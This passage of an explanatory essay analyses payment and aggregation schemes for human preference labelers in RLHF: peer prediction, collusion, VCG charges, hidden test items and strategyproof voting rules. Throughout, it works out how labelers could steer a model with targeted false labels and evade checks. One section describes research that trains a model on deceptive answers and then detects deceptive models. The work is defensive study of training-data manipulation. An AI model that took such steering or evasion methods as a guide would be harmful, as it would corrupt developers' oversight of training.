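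Most of the theorems also treat an opinion as a clear yes or no. Labelers usually have a graded impression and must choose a cutoff for answering yes. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) examines well-known schemes under this more realistic assumption and finds that only certain cutoffs remain equilibria, some of them unstable.

Paying labelers simply for agreeing with each other can make their cutoff for "harmful" drift. Suppose they all call an answer harmful only when it strikes them as very harmful. A labeler whose impression falls exactly at the cutoff will expect a colleague's impression to be milder, because extreme impressions are partly noise. That labeler is therefore more likely to match the colleague by reporting "not harmful." As each labeler raises their cutoff a little, "not harmful" becomes even more likely to match, and the label gradually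 stops carrying information.

Labelers must also be *risk-neutral*, valuing a 10 percent chance of $10 as much as a certain dollar. For people who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest paying with lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. They also suggest averaging a labeler's score over several other labelers.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that many real rewards depend on a threshold, such as a bonus for passing a certain score. It gives an example in which correlated agreement rewards dishonesty under such a scheme. Alice and Bob answer two yes-or-no questions. Alice gets the worst possible score only if she gives different answers to the two questions and Bob disagrees with both. With the agreement rates in the table, this happens 4.5 percent of the time if Alice is honest,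 and never if she gives the same answer twice. A contractor who would lose the job for the worst score might therefore give the same answer twice without reading the questions, even though honest answers score higher on average.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *stochastic dominance*, which requires that honesty give a labeler at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. None of the three widely studied schemes they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions. Converting the final score into a lottery for a single prize meets it but loses information. For a simple scheme that pays for agreement over 100 questions, the conversion makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its noise.

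Their alternative, *enforced agreement*, fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear. If the quota is 50 "yes" and 50 "no" and Alice says "yes" 60 times, the software changes ten randomly chosen "yes" answers to "no", and she earns money for the matches that remain. Saying "yes" more often to match the majority no longer helps her. The researchers proved that this method meets the stricter standard when there are two possible answers and one person's answer makes the same answer from another more likely.

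In simulations of 50 workers, based on real labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The proof does not extend to labels with more than two values. It also assumes that the other labeler is honest, so it does not show whether a group of labelers would be honest.

### Do people settle on honesty?

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme. Participants played a repeated game in real time, and the researchers used a statistical model to infer their strategies from their moves. Players coordinated on uninformative reports. Honesty was not the natural choice even when some uninformative equilibria were unattractive or did not exist. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

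The payments thus gave people who would otherwise have told the truth a reason to look for a more profitable strategy. In this game, honest reporting took about as much effort as strategic reporting. Honest labeling of long answers takes extra effort because labelers have to read them, and labelers paid a flat rate have a reason to skip the reading. Players in a repeated game can also learn from one another's moves more easily than contractors who work separately, although contractors can talk online.

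*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three studies with better results, in which participants reported truthfully. One of them used the truth serum to ask researchers about their own questionable research practices. People answering such a survey alone have little chance to coordinate, which may partly explain the better results.

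### When occasional checking works better

Labelers can coordinate without communicating if they all notice the same easy cue. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that peer prediction cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something easier to observe. In their main example, students grading one another's essays can see length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. They prove that any scheme designed without knowledge of how opinions are distributed will, in some settings, pay everyone more for following such a cue than for judging quality.

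In the earlier example, two labelers who always vote for the longer reply agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 0.5w without reading anything, compared with 0.2w for honest work. Chen and colleagues' payment has the same weakness. Votes based on length never form a circle, and labelers who vote this way on three replies of different lengths earn 2 points a third of the time, or 0.67 on average. That is the highest average any group can earn if the replies are equally promising beforehand, and honest labelers earn less whenever their votes are noisy.

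Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore recommend occasional checking by a trusted evaluator. The developer checks a random share $p$ of the labels, pays for agreement with the evaluator on those, and pays a flat amount for the rest. Suppose the payment on a checked item again averages 0.2w for careful work and zero for following the cue. If reading an item costs the labeler $c$ in time and effort, honesty pays when

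$$p\times 0.2w>c.$$

If $c$ is 5 cents, the developer must check 25 percent of labels when $w$ is 1 dollar, but only 2.5 percent when $w$ is 10 dollars. At these rates, honesty is a labeler's best choice whatever other labelers do.

Now suppose the developer uses peer prediction on the unchecked labels instead of a flat payment. With $w$ = $1, honest work earns 15 cents after the cost of reading, while each member of a group that follows the cue earns $0.50 \times (1-p)$ dollars. Honesty pays the group more only when the developer checks more than 70 percent of labels. Even with very high payments, the required share never falls below 60 percent. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, none of the peer-prediction schemes they knew of reduces the amount of checking required.

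The comparison favors checking because it requires a guarantee against the most profitable shortcut labelers could share. A developer who doubted that labelers would find that shortcut could use fewer checks. The researchers also count only the number of checks and leave out the size of payments, because they had grades and virtual points in mind rather than wages.

Checking labels requires an evaluator whose judgment should be the standard. Like any comparison with the designers' own labels, it suits labelers who stand in for the designers, but not those who represent the public. One clear advantage of random checks over ready-made calibration tasks is that labelers cannot tell which items are safe to lie about.

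### Peer prediction among language models

Researchers have recently applied these payments to AI systems. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models' answers without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ scores

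$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

For instance, an answer that raises the expert's estimate from 10 to 30 percent earns ln 3 = 1.10. The expert does not have to judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

In the training experiment, the researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, where the preferred answer was the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

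Peer prediction was also better than AI judges at recognizing deceptive models much larger than the model assessing them. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more heavily on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score.

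Results varied a good deal with the choice of expert. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80 percent of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert assessing a 7-billion-parameter model did so on only 44 percent. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter expert's scores were negatively correlated with correct answers. The researchers recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some answer key.

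Qiu and colleagues prove resistance to *unilateral* deception, in which one participant lies while the others are honest. Their basic theorem assumes that everyone shares the same prior. A second theorem allows different priors if there are enough participants and experts. For a four-option question, with modest differences in belief and a small tolerance for gains from lying, about 1,500 of each are sufficient under its formula, though fewer may be enough. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

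Neither theorem covers coalitions. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers outscored deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but scored lower when two or three were. Honest answers did better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The experiments also used questions with correct answers, though the scoring did not use those answers. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Preference labels on tone, tact or politics are probably closer to the humanities in this respect.

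## Do those payments survive a labeler who cares what the model does?

Payments can outweigh an outside stake if they are large enough. Suppose a labeler values a change in the model's behavior at $V$ dollars and needs $k$ false labels to bring it about. Each false label is then worth $V/k$ to them, and honesty is their best choice only if

$$\text{pay lost by one false label} > \frac{V}{k}.$$

### What honesty costs the developer

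In the earlier example of payments that subtract chance agreement, a labeler earned 0.2w per item on average for honest answers and lost 0.2w for inverted ones, so each inverted label costs the labeler 0.4w. If the labeler values the outcome at $5,000 and needs 200 inverted labels, each is worth $25 to them, and w must reach $62.50 to offset that. The developer cannot tell which labelers have a stake, so it has to offer everyone the same terms. Every honest labeler then earns $12.50 a label on average, or $125,000 for 10,000 labels.

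Deterring a labeler who values a change to the model at $5,000 would take $125,000 in payments, 25 times the stake. If 50 inverted labels were enough to make the change, each would be worth $100 to the labeler, and the total would rise to $500,000. Narrow changes to a model are therefore the most expensive to deter, because they usually take few false labels.

Deterring false votes probably requires higher payments than this, because 0.4w is only the average loss from a false vote. On a close call, colleagues split almost evenly, so a labeler who inverts their vote loses almost nothing, yet that vote has the same weight as any other in training the reward model. A labeler who casts false votes only on close calls could therefore steer the model while losing much less pay.

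A developer might try to recover the money by charging labelers $12.50 per label up front and paying them a normal wage. Honest labelers would earn back the charge on average, but the standard deviation of their pay over 100 labels would be about $420, so few people would accept the job.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) allows for outside benefits by requiring honest reports to earn more than false ones by a chosen margin. In its example, customers report on a plumber and earn money only if their report matches another customer's, with $2.62 for a matching complaint and $1.54 for matching praise. Whatever their experience, customers can then expect to earn $1 more by reporting honestly than by lying, and honest customers earn about $1.40 on average. The payments grow in proportion to the margin, so offsetting a benefit of $25 per report would take an average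 payment of about $35 per honest report. This figure is high partly because Jurca and Faltings allow no negative payments, since most online forums cannot fine their users.

### Stakes that have no affordable price

These calculations assume that the developer knows how large the stake is. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing a park or a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor knew that a booking there was worth $100 to the forecaster, the mayor could add $100 to the forecaster's fee whenever the ceremony took place in the park. The forecaster would then no longer care about the venue, and an ordinary proper scoring rule would work again.

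Boutilier shows that when the mayor knows the forecaster's interest only roughly, payments can limit the incentive to misreport but cannot generally remove it. Developers will rarely know labelers' stakes even roughly. Asking labelers would not help much, because they could invent a stake to collect the compensation.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a stricter limit. In their example, a city spends money on flood barriers in proportion to the average risk that $n$ experts report. It later pays the experts according to whether an extreme weather event occurred. Let $\beta$ be the budget for these payments, $\gamma$ the combined size of the experts' stakes in each unit of spending, and $\ell$ the rate at which spending rises with reported risk. Whatever the payment scheme, there are beliefs for which the city's spending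 will be wrong by at least about

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n}.$$

A larger budget shrinks this error but never removes it. Suppose shading a forecast by a small amount $d$ lowers an expert's expected pay by $bd^2$ but gains them $gd$ by influencing the decision. Their best choice is $d=g/2b$, which is always above zero, because a small enough lie loses them less in pay than they gain from the influence. Ratings on a fine scale can be shaded in the same way. A yes-or-no label allows a small lie only on a close call, so a finite payment can deter a labeler from inverting a clear one.

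Bribes are easier to stop than personal stakes. Wüthrich and colleagues model a city that spends money on barriers and a briber who promises an expert a share of that spending. The briber must pay that share on the whole amount, including what the city would have spent without the bribe. They show that if the city would have spent something anyway, a large enough budget for paying experts can stop bribery completely, because the experts then have so much pay to lose that even a small bribe costs the briber more than it brings in. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products might make the same calculation and give up.

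These results depend on an event that the city can observe later, and preference labels have no such event. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction model that handled competing incentives from outside the scheme. Jurca and Faltings add a margin, but they treat the outside benefit as a known sum and don't model how it depends on the decision.

Developers may be unable to pay enough to outweigh an ideological or state-backed stake. At the ratio in the first example, if a government valued a change in the model's behavior at $10 million, the developer would have to pay labelers $250 million. The government could also reimburse its agents for any pay they lost. A labeler who believes that a model's answers about abortion lead to deaths may refuse to set that belief aside for any sum.

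### Groups that agree in advance

Peer prediction also assumes that a labeler's colleagues are honest. Suppose a share $f$ of the people who label a topic always give the same agreed answer, and the developer measures chance agreement on other topics. As before, two honest labelers agree on a shared item 70 percent of the time, while an agreed answer matches an honest one 50 percent of the time. A member of the coalition earns on average

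$$w\,[\,f+0.5(1-f)-0.5\,]=0.5fw,$$

and an honest labeler earns

$$w\,[\,0.5f+0.7(1-f)-0.5\,]=0.2(1-f)w.$$

Collusion pays more once $f$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent, even for people with no outside stake.

A stake in the model's behavior lowers that threshold. If half of the agreed answers are false and each false one is worth $25 to the labeler, steering adds $12.50 per item. At w = $62.50, a lone labeler gains the same whether or not they steer, so a single accomplice makes steering more profitable. Deterring a coalition of 10 percent requires raising w to $96, and deterring one of 20 percent requires $208. Once the coalition reaches 2/7, no value of w is enough.

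The developer can instead measure chance agreement within the topic. Labelers who always give the same answer then earn nothing. But most people trying to steer a paired comparison would choose whichever reply favors their party or product, and that reply is sometimes A and sometimes B. Accomplices who follow this cue still profit from matching, as do labelers who all vote for the longer reply. Each accomplice earns 0.5fw again, and the threshold returns to 2/7.

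Some coalition members may not care about pay. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a limit on the share of such adversaries one peer prediction scheme can tolerate before honesty stops paying for everyone else. If honest participants make errors 15 percent of the time in each direction and a perfect classifier is possible, the adversaries must make up less than 41 percent. If the error rate is 30 percent, the limit falls to 29 percent. Labelers often disagree on subtle questions, so the limit there would be low.

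### Payments built to resist coalitions

In both the plumber and product-review examples, customers who all gave the same report would earn more than honest ones. Jurca and Faltings described this problem in an earlier paper, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*. Raising the payments to offset an outside stake would also raise the reward for collusion.

One remedy for collusion is to compare each report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of them agree with it. Honest customers' reports on a good plumber often fit this pattern, because even good plumbers sometimes disappoint a customer, but reports from a group that always gives the same answer never do. How much such payments can achieve depends on the colluding group.

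| Coalition | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone joins and members share their earnings | Nothing |
| Everyone joins and compares experiences before reporting | They cannot make honesty strictly the best choice |
| Everyone joins and agrees on roles beforehand, without sharing earnings | Honesty can be an equilibrium, but never the only one |
| More than half join, without sharing earnings, and the rest are honest | They cannot make honesty a member's best choice whatever the other members report |
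| Less than a third join, without sharing earnings, and the rest are honest | They can usually make honesty each member's best choice at little extra cost |
| One person controls all reports but one | They can make honesty pay, at a very high price |

Letting labelers share their reports with each other is damaging because a labeler who knows the other reports also knows which report will earn more. That report is the same whether their own experience was good or bad, so the payment cannot reward them for telling the truth about it.

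The one-third figure comes from 5,000 randomly generated problems that Jurca and Faltings solved by computer. Above that share, the cost rose exponentially. It was higher still when one person controlled several accounts, because gains on one account could make up for losses on another. The largest payment for a single report was about $46 when the payments made honesty only $1 more profitable than lying for someone who controlled three of the six reports on a plumber. With the same $1 margin, it was $5,569 for someone who controlled five.

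Colluding labelers' share of the reports on an item matters more than their share of the workforce. If 10 percent of a large workforce collude and the developer randomly assigns four labelers to each item, about 5 percent of items will have two or more colluders. If only twelve labelers are qualified to judge a specialized topic, four colluders make up a third of them. The developer must also know how opinions are distributed and roughly how many labelers are colluding, and it must buy at least four labels per item.

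### Charging people for their influence

Another approach assumes that participants care about the outcome and charges them for changing it. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, a standard tool of auction theory, each participant pays the loss their report causes everyone else, as measured by the others' reports.

Suppose one labeler values outcome A at 3, and two others value outcome B at 2 each. With honest reports, B wins by 4 to 3. The first labeler could make A win by claiming to value it at 5, but would then have to pay the 4 that the others lose. Since A is worth only 3 to the first labeler, lying would leave that labeler 1 worse off.

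Someone who really valued A at 5 would report that, pay 4 and win. VCG payments therefore charge for steering, but the richest or most committed participant can still buy the result. An honest report under VCG states how much a labeler wants an outcome. That may suit labelers who represent the public, but it doesn't tell a developer whether an answer is accurate.

Two labelers who overstate together can avoid the charge. Suppose the two supporters of B value it at only 1 each, so A should win by 3 to 2. If each claims to value B at 4, B wins by 8 to 3. If either were removed, B would still win by 4 to 3, so neither alone changes the result and neither pays anything. The supporter of A loses 3. One person with two accounts could do the same.

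In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply VCG payments to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They consider a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as a company's departments. Each group reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. Training maximizes the members' total reward minus the usual drift penalty.

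Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating, for example by pretending to like its least favorite answers even less than it does. With VCG payments, honesty is a group's best choice whatever the other groups report. For common forms of the drift penalty, Sun and colleagues also prove that any other payments that make honesty best differ from VCG payments only by an amount that the group's own report does not affect. A provider therefore cannot make honesty best without charging for influence.

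The researchers tested the payments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. When a group overstated its size or its preferences, it got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the improvement was worth to it. A second test, on summaries, used the same design. The researchers used reward models in place of people and tried only these two kinds of exaggeration.

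To calculate the exact payments, the provider must also do an extra training run without each group. That might be practical for five departments but not for thousands of labelers. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions of the model saved during the main run instead. This gives up the strict guarantee, though they expect manipulation to be difficult in practice. But An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that some auction rules learned by neural networks looked truthful in training only because the search for profitable lies was too weak.

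Fine-tuning blends preferences rather than picking a single winner, so accomplices would still pay something, but they could make the charge small. With a quadratic drift penalty, one of the forms Sun and colleagues consider, each participant's charge is proportional to the square of their pull on the model. If someone divides the same pull evenly among ten accounts, each account pays a hundredth of the original charge, and together they pay a tenth.

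### Checks against known answers

A coalition cannot weaken a comparison with trusted answers, so random checks like those Gao and colleagues recommend would avoid the 2/7 threshold. But they would not reduce what the developer pays for honest labels. If the developer checks 2.5 percent of labels, w must be 40 times as high, or $2,500, to deter the labeler in the first example, and honest labelers still earn $12.50 a label on average.

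Checking lets a developer discard the labels of any steerer it catches. If the developer does this before training, the steerer gains nothing, however much they care what the model does, but steerers are hard to catch.

Many developers mix hidden test items into the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that pays a bonus if an annotator does well enough on $n$ checked items. Because annotators adjust their effort to the test, its error shrinks only at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, much more slowly than standard statistical theory predicts. Going from 100 items to 400 would cut the error by a little more than half. The test items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In the paper's experiments, such items revealed annotators' behavior better than the instructions that surveys use to catch inattentive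 people.

Like calibration tasks, such items do not catch someone who lies only on contested subjects. Contracts that reward overall quality have a similar gap. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) represents an annotator's choice of quality as a single number from 0 to 1. An annotator who is 5 percent accurate on a topic that makes up 2 percent of the work, and 95 percent accurate on the rest, is still 93 percent accurate overall.

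Ordinary users are harder to test because they write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right).$$

A fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time when $\mu$ is 0.74, while someone who clicks at random picks it half the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and the developer drops the lowest-scoring users.

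Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and coin tosses supplied the careless ones. After the developer dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of users, models trained with DPO beat the starting model 1 to 6 percentage points more often than models trained on everyone's votes. The method needs a clear gap between the two models that write the replies. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

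The formula does not account for deliberate lying. Someone who always inverted their choice would pick the stronger model 26 percent of the time, and the filter would probably drop them as careless. But a user who answered 48 prompts honestly and inverted two would pick it about 72 percent of the time. Chance alone moves an honest user's rate by about 6 points over 50 choices, so this user would look fully attentive. Cai and Li assume a user's attentiveness stays the same across prompts and suggest letting it vary in future work. Even with that change, the developer would need enough votes from one user on one subject to notice the difference.

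### The cost of looking in the right place

Trusted re-labeling has the same problem. Suppose a labeler judges 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 50 topics and inverts all 200 labels on one topic. A trusted reviewer disagrees with 20 percent of honest labels and 80 percent of inverted ones. If the reviewer re-labels 200 pairs at random, only about four will come from the affected topic. The reviewer will disagree with this labeler about 42 times and with an honest labeler about 40 times. That gap is much smaller than the usual variation in either count, which is five or six.

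Ten checks on the topic the labeler is steering would work far better. If the developer investigates anyone with six or more disagreements, it will catch the steerer 97 percent of the time and wrongly suspect an honest labeler 0.6 percent of the time. But if the developer doesn't know the topic, it would need ten checks on each of the 50 topics, or 500 per labeler. For 300 labelers, that means 150,000 checks, costing $300,000 at $2 each and raising about 95 false alarms. A second round of checks would clear most of those.

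Checking only the five topics most likely to attract steering would reduce the cost to $30,000 but leave the other 45 unprotected. Narrower subjects are even harder to check. If the same work covered 5,000 companies, each labeler would have only two labels per company, too few to judge any labeler.

The calculation also depends on the reviewer agreeing with most honest labelers. On a divisive topic, a labeler who sincerely holds a minority view may disagree with the reviewer as often as a labeler who is trying to steer the model, and more checks would not help the reviewer distinguish between them.

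## Can the rule that combines labels make steering pointless?

A developer can also defend a model without payments, by choosing how to combine the labels. Suppose five labelers say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 5. If the last two both report 10, the mean rises to 6.2, but the median stays at 5.

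The median is *strategyproof* here, which means no single labeler can get an outcome they like better by misreporting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a general test for this property, based on work by Barberà and Peleg from 1990. The other labelers' reports limit which outcomes each labeler can produce, and a rule is strategyproof if an honest report always gets the labeler their favorite of those outcomes. When the others report 2, 4, 5 and 6, the labeler who wants 8 can produce any median from 4 to 5, and an honest 8 produces 5, the best available. Under the mean, the same labeler can produce anything from 3.6 to 5.4, but an honest 8 produces only 5, so the labeler gets a better outcome by reporting 10.

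The two labelers who want more bluntness gain nothing by acting together either, because they can't raise the median without help from someone who wants 5 or less.

But someone can still shift the median by adding accounts. If they add two that report 10, the median of the seven answers is 6. The shift is larger when honest labelers are divided. With honest answers of 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, the median is 2, and two extra accounts reporting 10 raise it to 9.

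The median also requires several votes on the same pair of answers, but most pairs get only one or a few. A developer who wants the median's protection must therefore estimate each labeler's general preferences and take the median of those estimates, which makes the problem harder.

### Why no rule works for every question

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that the median's success is an exception. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

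The median is an exception because the scale limits which preferences people can have. For example, someone whose ideal is 8 prefers 6 to 5. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Chatbot answers usually have no such natural order.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to RLHF. In the paper's model, an answer has features, such as detail or warmth, and each labeler privately gives every feature a weight. An answer's value to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. The developer estimates the weights from the labeler's votes, and a labeler who wants to steer votes as if their weights were different.

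They first show that labelers can manipulate two existing methods. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is meant to find the model that labelers value most on average. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's value to them appears to be 0 and its total drops to 0.5, so B wins with 0.75. Labeler 1's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

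The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is meant to help whichever labeler is worst off. Labeler 1 defeats it with a similar lie, because pretending to dislike warmth makes them look like the person answer A serves worst.

One such labeler can make the group lose nearly all the value it could have had. In a simplified version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, ten labelers each value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. An eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 10 to 0.01. Now suppose B contains bullet points, which nobody cares about, and the eleventh labeler claims to love them so much that B is worth 11. B wins, so the group's total value falls from 10 to 0.01, and the labeler who lied gains 0.01.

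This works because the honest labelers' preferences are much weaker than the strongest preference the method accepts. In paired comparisons, a labeler can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same option every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who values A one point above B chooses A 73 percent of the time, so someone who always chooses A appears to have a far stronger preference. Pooling everyone's votes in a single reward model, which is the more common practice, limits this exaggeration because the eleventh labeler then supplies only one vote in eleven.

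### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model worth only $1/k$ as much to the group as the best one, however many votes each labeler casts. Their proof turns the training method into an election.

Suppose ten labelers judge several possible answers to one prompt, and each values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.99 and the rest at almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, the election is too, so by the theorem either one labeler is a dictator or only two answers can ever win.

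Suppose the rule makes one of the ten labelers a dictator, whose first choice always wins. If the other nine rank that answer last and the dictator's second choice first, the winning answer might be worth about 1 to the group, while the dictator's second choice is worth 9.99. If the rule instead lets only two answers win, all ten labelers might consider both nearly worthless.

Choosing by lottery does not help. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery over rankings can only mix dictatorships with rules restricted to two options. Suppose the ten labelers all have different first choices but the same second choice. Using a randomly drawn labeler's favorite is worth about 1 to the group, while the shared second choice is worth 9.9.

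These are worst cases, and most real groups of labelers agree on a lot. The result rules out a method that is both strategyproof and nearly optimal for every possible set of opinions. A developer who wants both properties has to assume something about the opinions or the model.

### A median of labelers' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues make an assumption about the model and use a five-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded votes most probable.

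1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's votes alone.
2. Find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those votes. More votes make the range narrower.
3. For each feature separately, take the median weight across labelers. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Rate each possible model by the lowest value that any of these medians assigns to it.
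5. Choose the model with the highest rating.

The method assumes that the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best model then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. If three labelers assign weights of 2, 1 and −5 to answer length, the median is 1 and the model's answers get longer. The result would be the same if the third labeler claimed −50, because the median would still be 1.

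Real features are rarely so independent. More detailed answers are usually longer, and more cautious ones often leave out something useful. When features are linked, a labeler may again gain by lying about one to change another, as labeler 1 did with warmth.

Even with independent features, the protection works only against labelers who act alone. Suppose three labelers vote on whether answers should be longer and whether they should contain more jokes. The first gains 3 from longer answers and loses 1 from jokes. The second gains 3 from jokes and loses 1 from longer answers. The third loses 3 from either change. If all three vote honestly, both changes fail two to one. If the first two agree to vote for each other's preferred change, both changes pass. The first two then gain 2 each, and the third loses 6.

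With independent features, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two limits. Let $d$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of votes per labeler and $k$ the number of labelers. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss to the group}\lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^{*}$ are larger when the labelers' pairs give little information about the models under consideration. A labeler can gain slightly by lying because estimation errors sometimes give a median weight the wrong sign, and exaggeration can guard against that. This exaggeration does not weaken the limit on the group's loss, since it points in the direction the labeler actually favors. A developer needs four times as many votes from each labeler to halve the possible gain from lying.

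Relying on the limit on the group's loss would take a very large number of votes. If there are 15 features and every unknown factor is 1, the first term falls to 0.1 with 1,500 labelers, but the second falls to 0.1 only if each of them casts more than three billion votes. The real requirement may be far lower, because the factor $k$ comes from adding up all the labelers' estimation errors.

The first term has a more basic problem. Its proof relies on the median opinion approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. That is true if opinions fall evenly on both sides of the average, but not if most people care slightly and a few care a great deal. If 80 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10, the median is 1 and the average is −1.2, however many labelers take part. The method would then increase the feature even though the group would be better off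 with less of it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and there appears to be no published test of their method on a language model. They assume that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features, and leave more complex reward models to future work.

### Ordinary training as an election

Ordinary reward models already apply a voting rule, even when developers do not think of it as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when labelers disagree, training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers:

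$$\text{Borda}(A)=\text{average over answers } B \text{ of } P(A\succ B).$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that training ranks answers by their average share of votes, which is the Borda count order. Training adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted share equals its average actual share, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share. The proof assumes unlimited votes on every pair of answers and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model has to generalize from scattered votes, so it follows the Borda count only approximately.

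Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival below options they like less. Suppose three labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins if everyone ranks honestly, but B wins if those two pretend to prefer C to A.

| Votes | A against B | A against C | B against C | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
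| Honest | 3–2 | 5–0 | 5–0 | 80% | 70% |
| Two labelers rank A last | 3–2 | 3–2 | 5–0 | 60% | 70% |

Nobody changed a vote between A and B. A developer who suspected foul play over that pair would find only honest labels.

The same result can occur when everyone votes honestly. Suppose C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and the two labelers who like B also prefer C to A. Their honest votes then match the table's last row, and B wins. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-copies, or *clones*, as a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Someone who supplies the candidate answers could also use it to steer the model without voting.

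Developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In both rows of the table, A beats each of the other answers and comes first. The two labelers' trick fails, and so does adding a clone. But the Copeland rule is not a dictatorship, so by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem it must be open to other manipulations. It also counts a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote.

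### When an honest vote is the best vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. Labelers must always vote for the answer they value more, and the trained model must face the same mix of choices as the labelers did. The model must also choose between two answers at random, using the probabilities it learned. It then behaves, on average, as if it picked a random labeler for each choice and followed that person's vote. If 60 percent of labelers vote for A, the model gives A 60 percent of the time, so a labeler who votes for the answer they like less can only make that answer more common.

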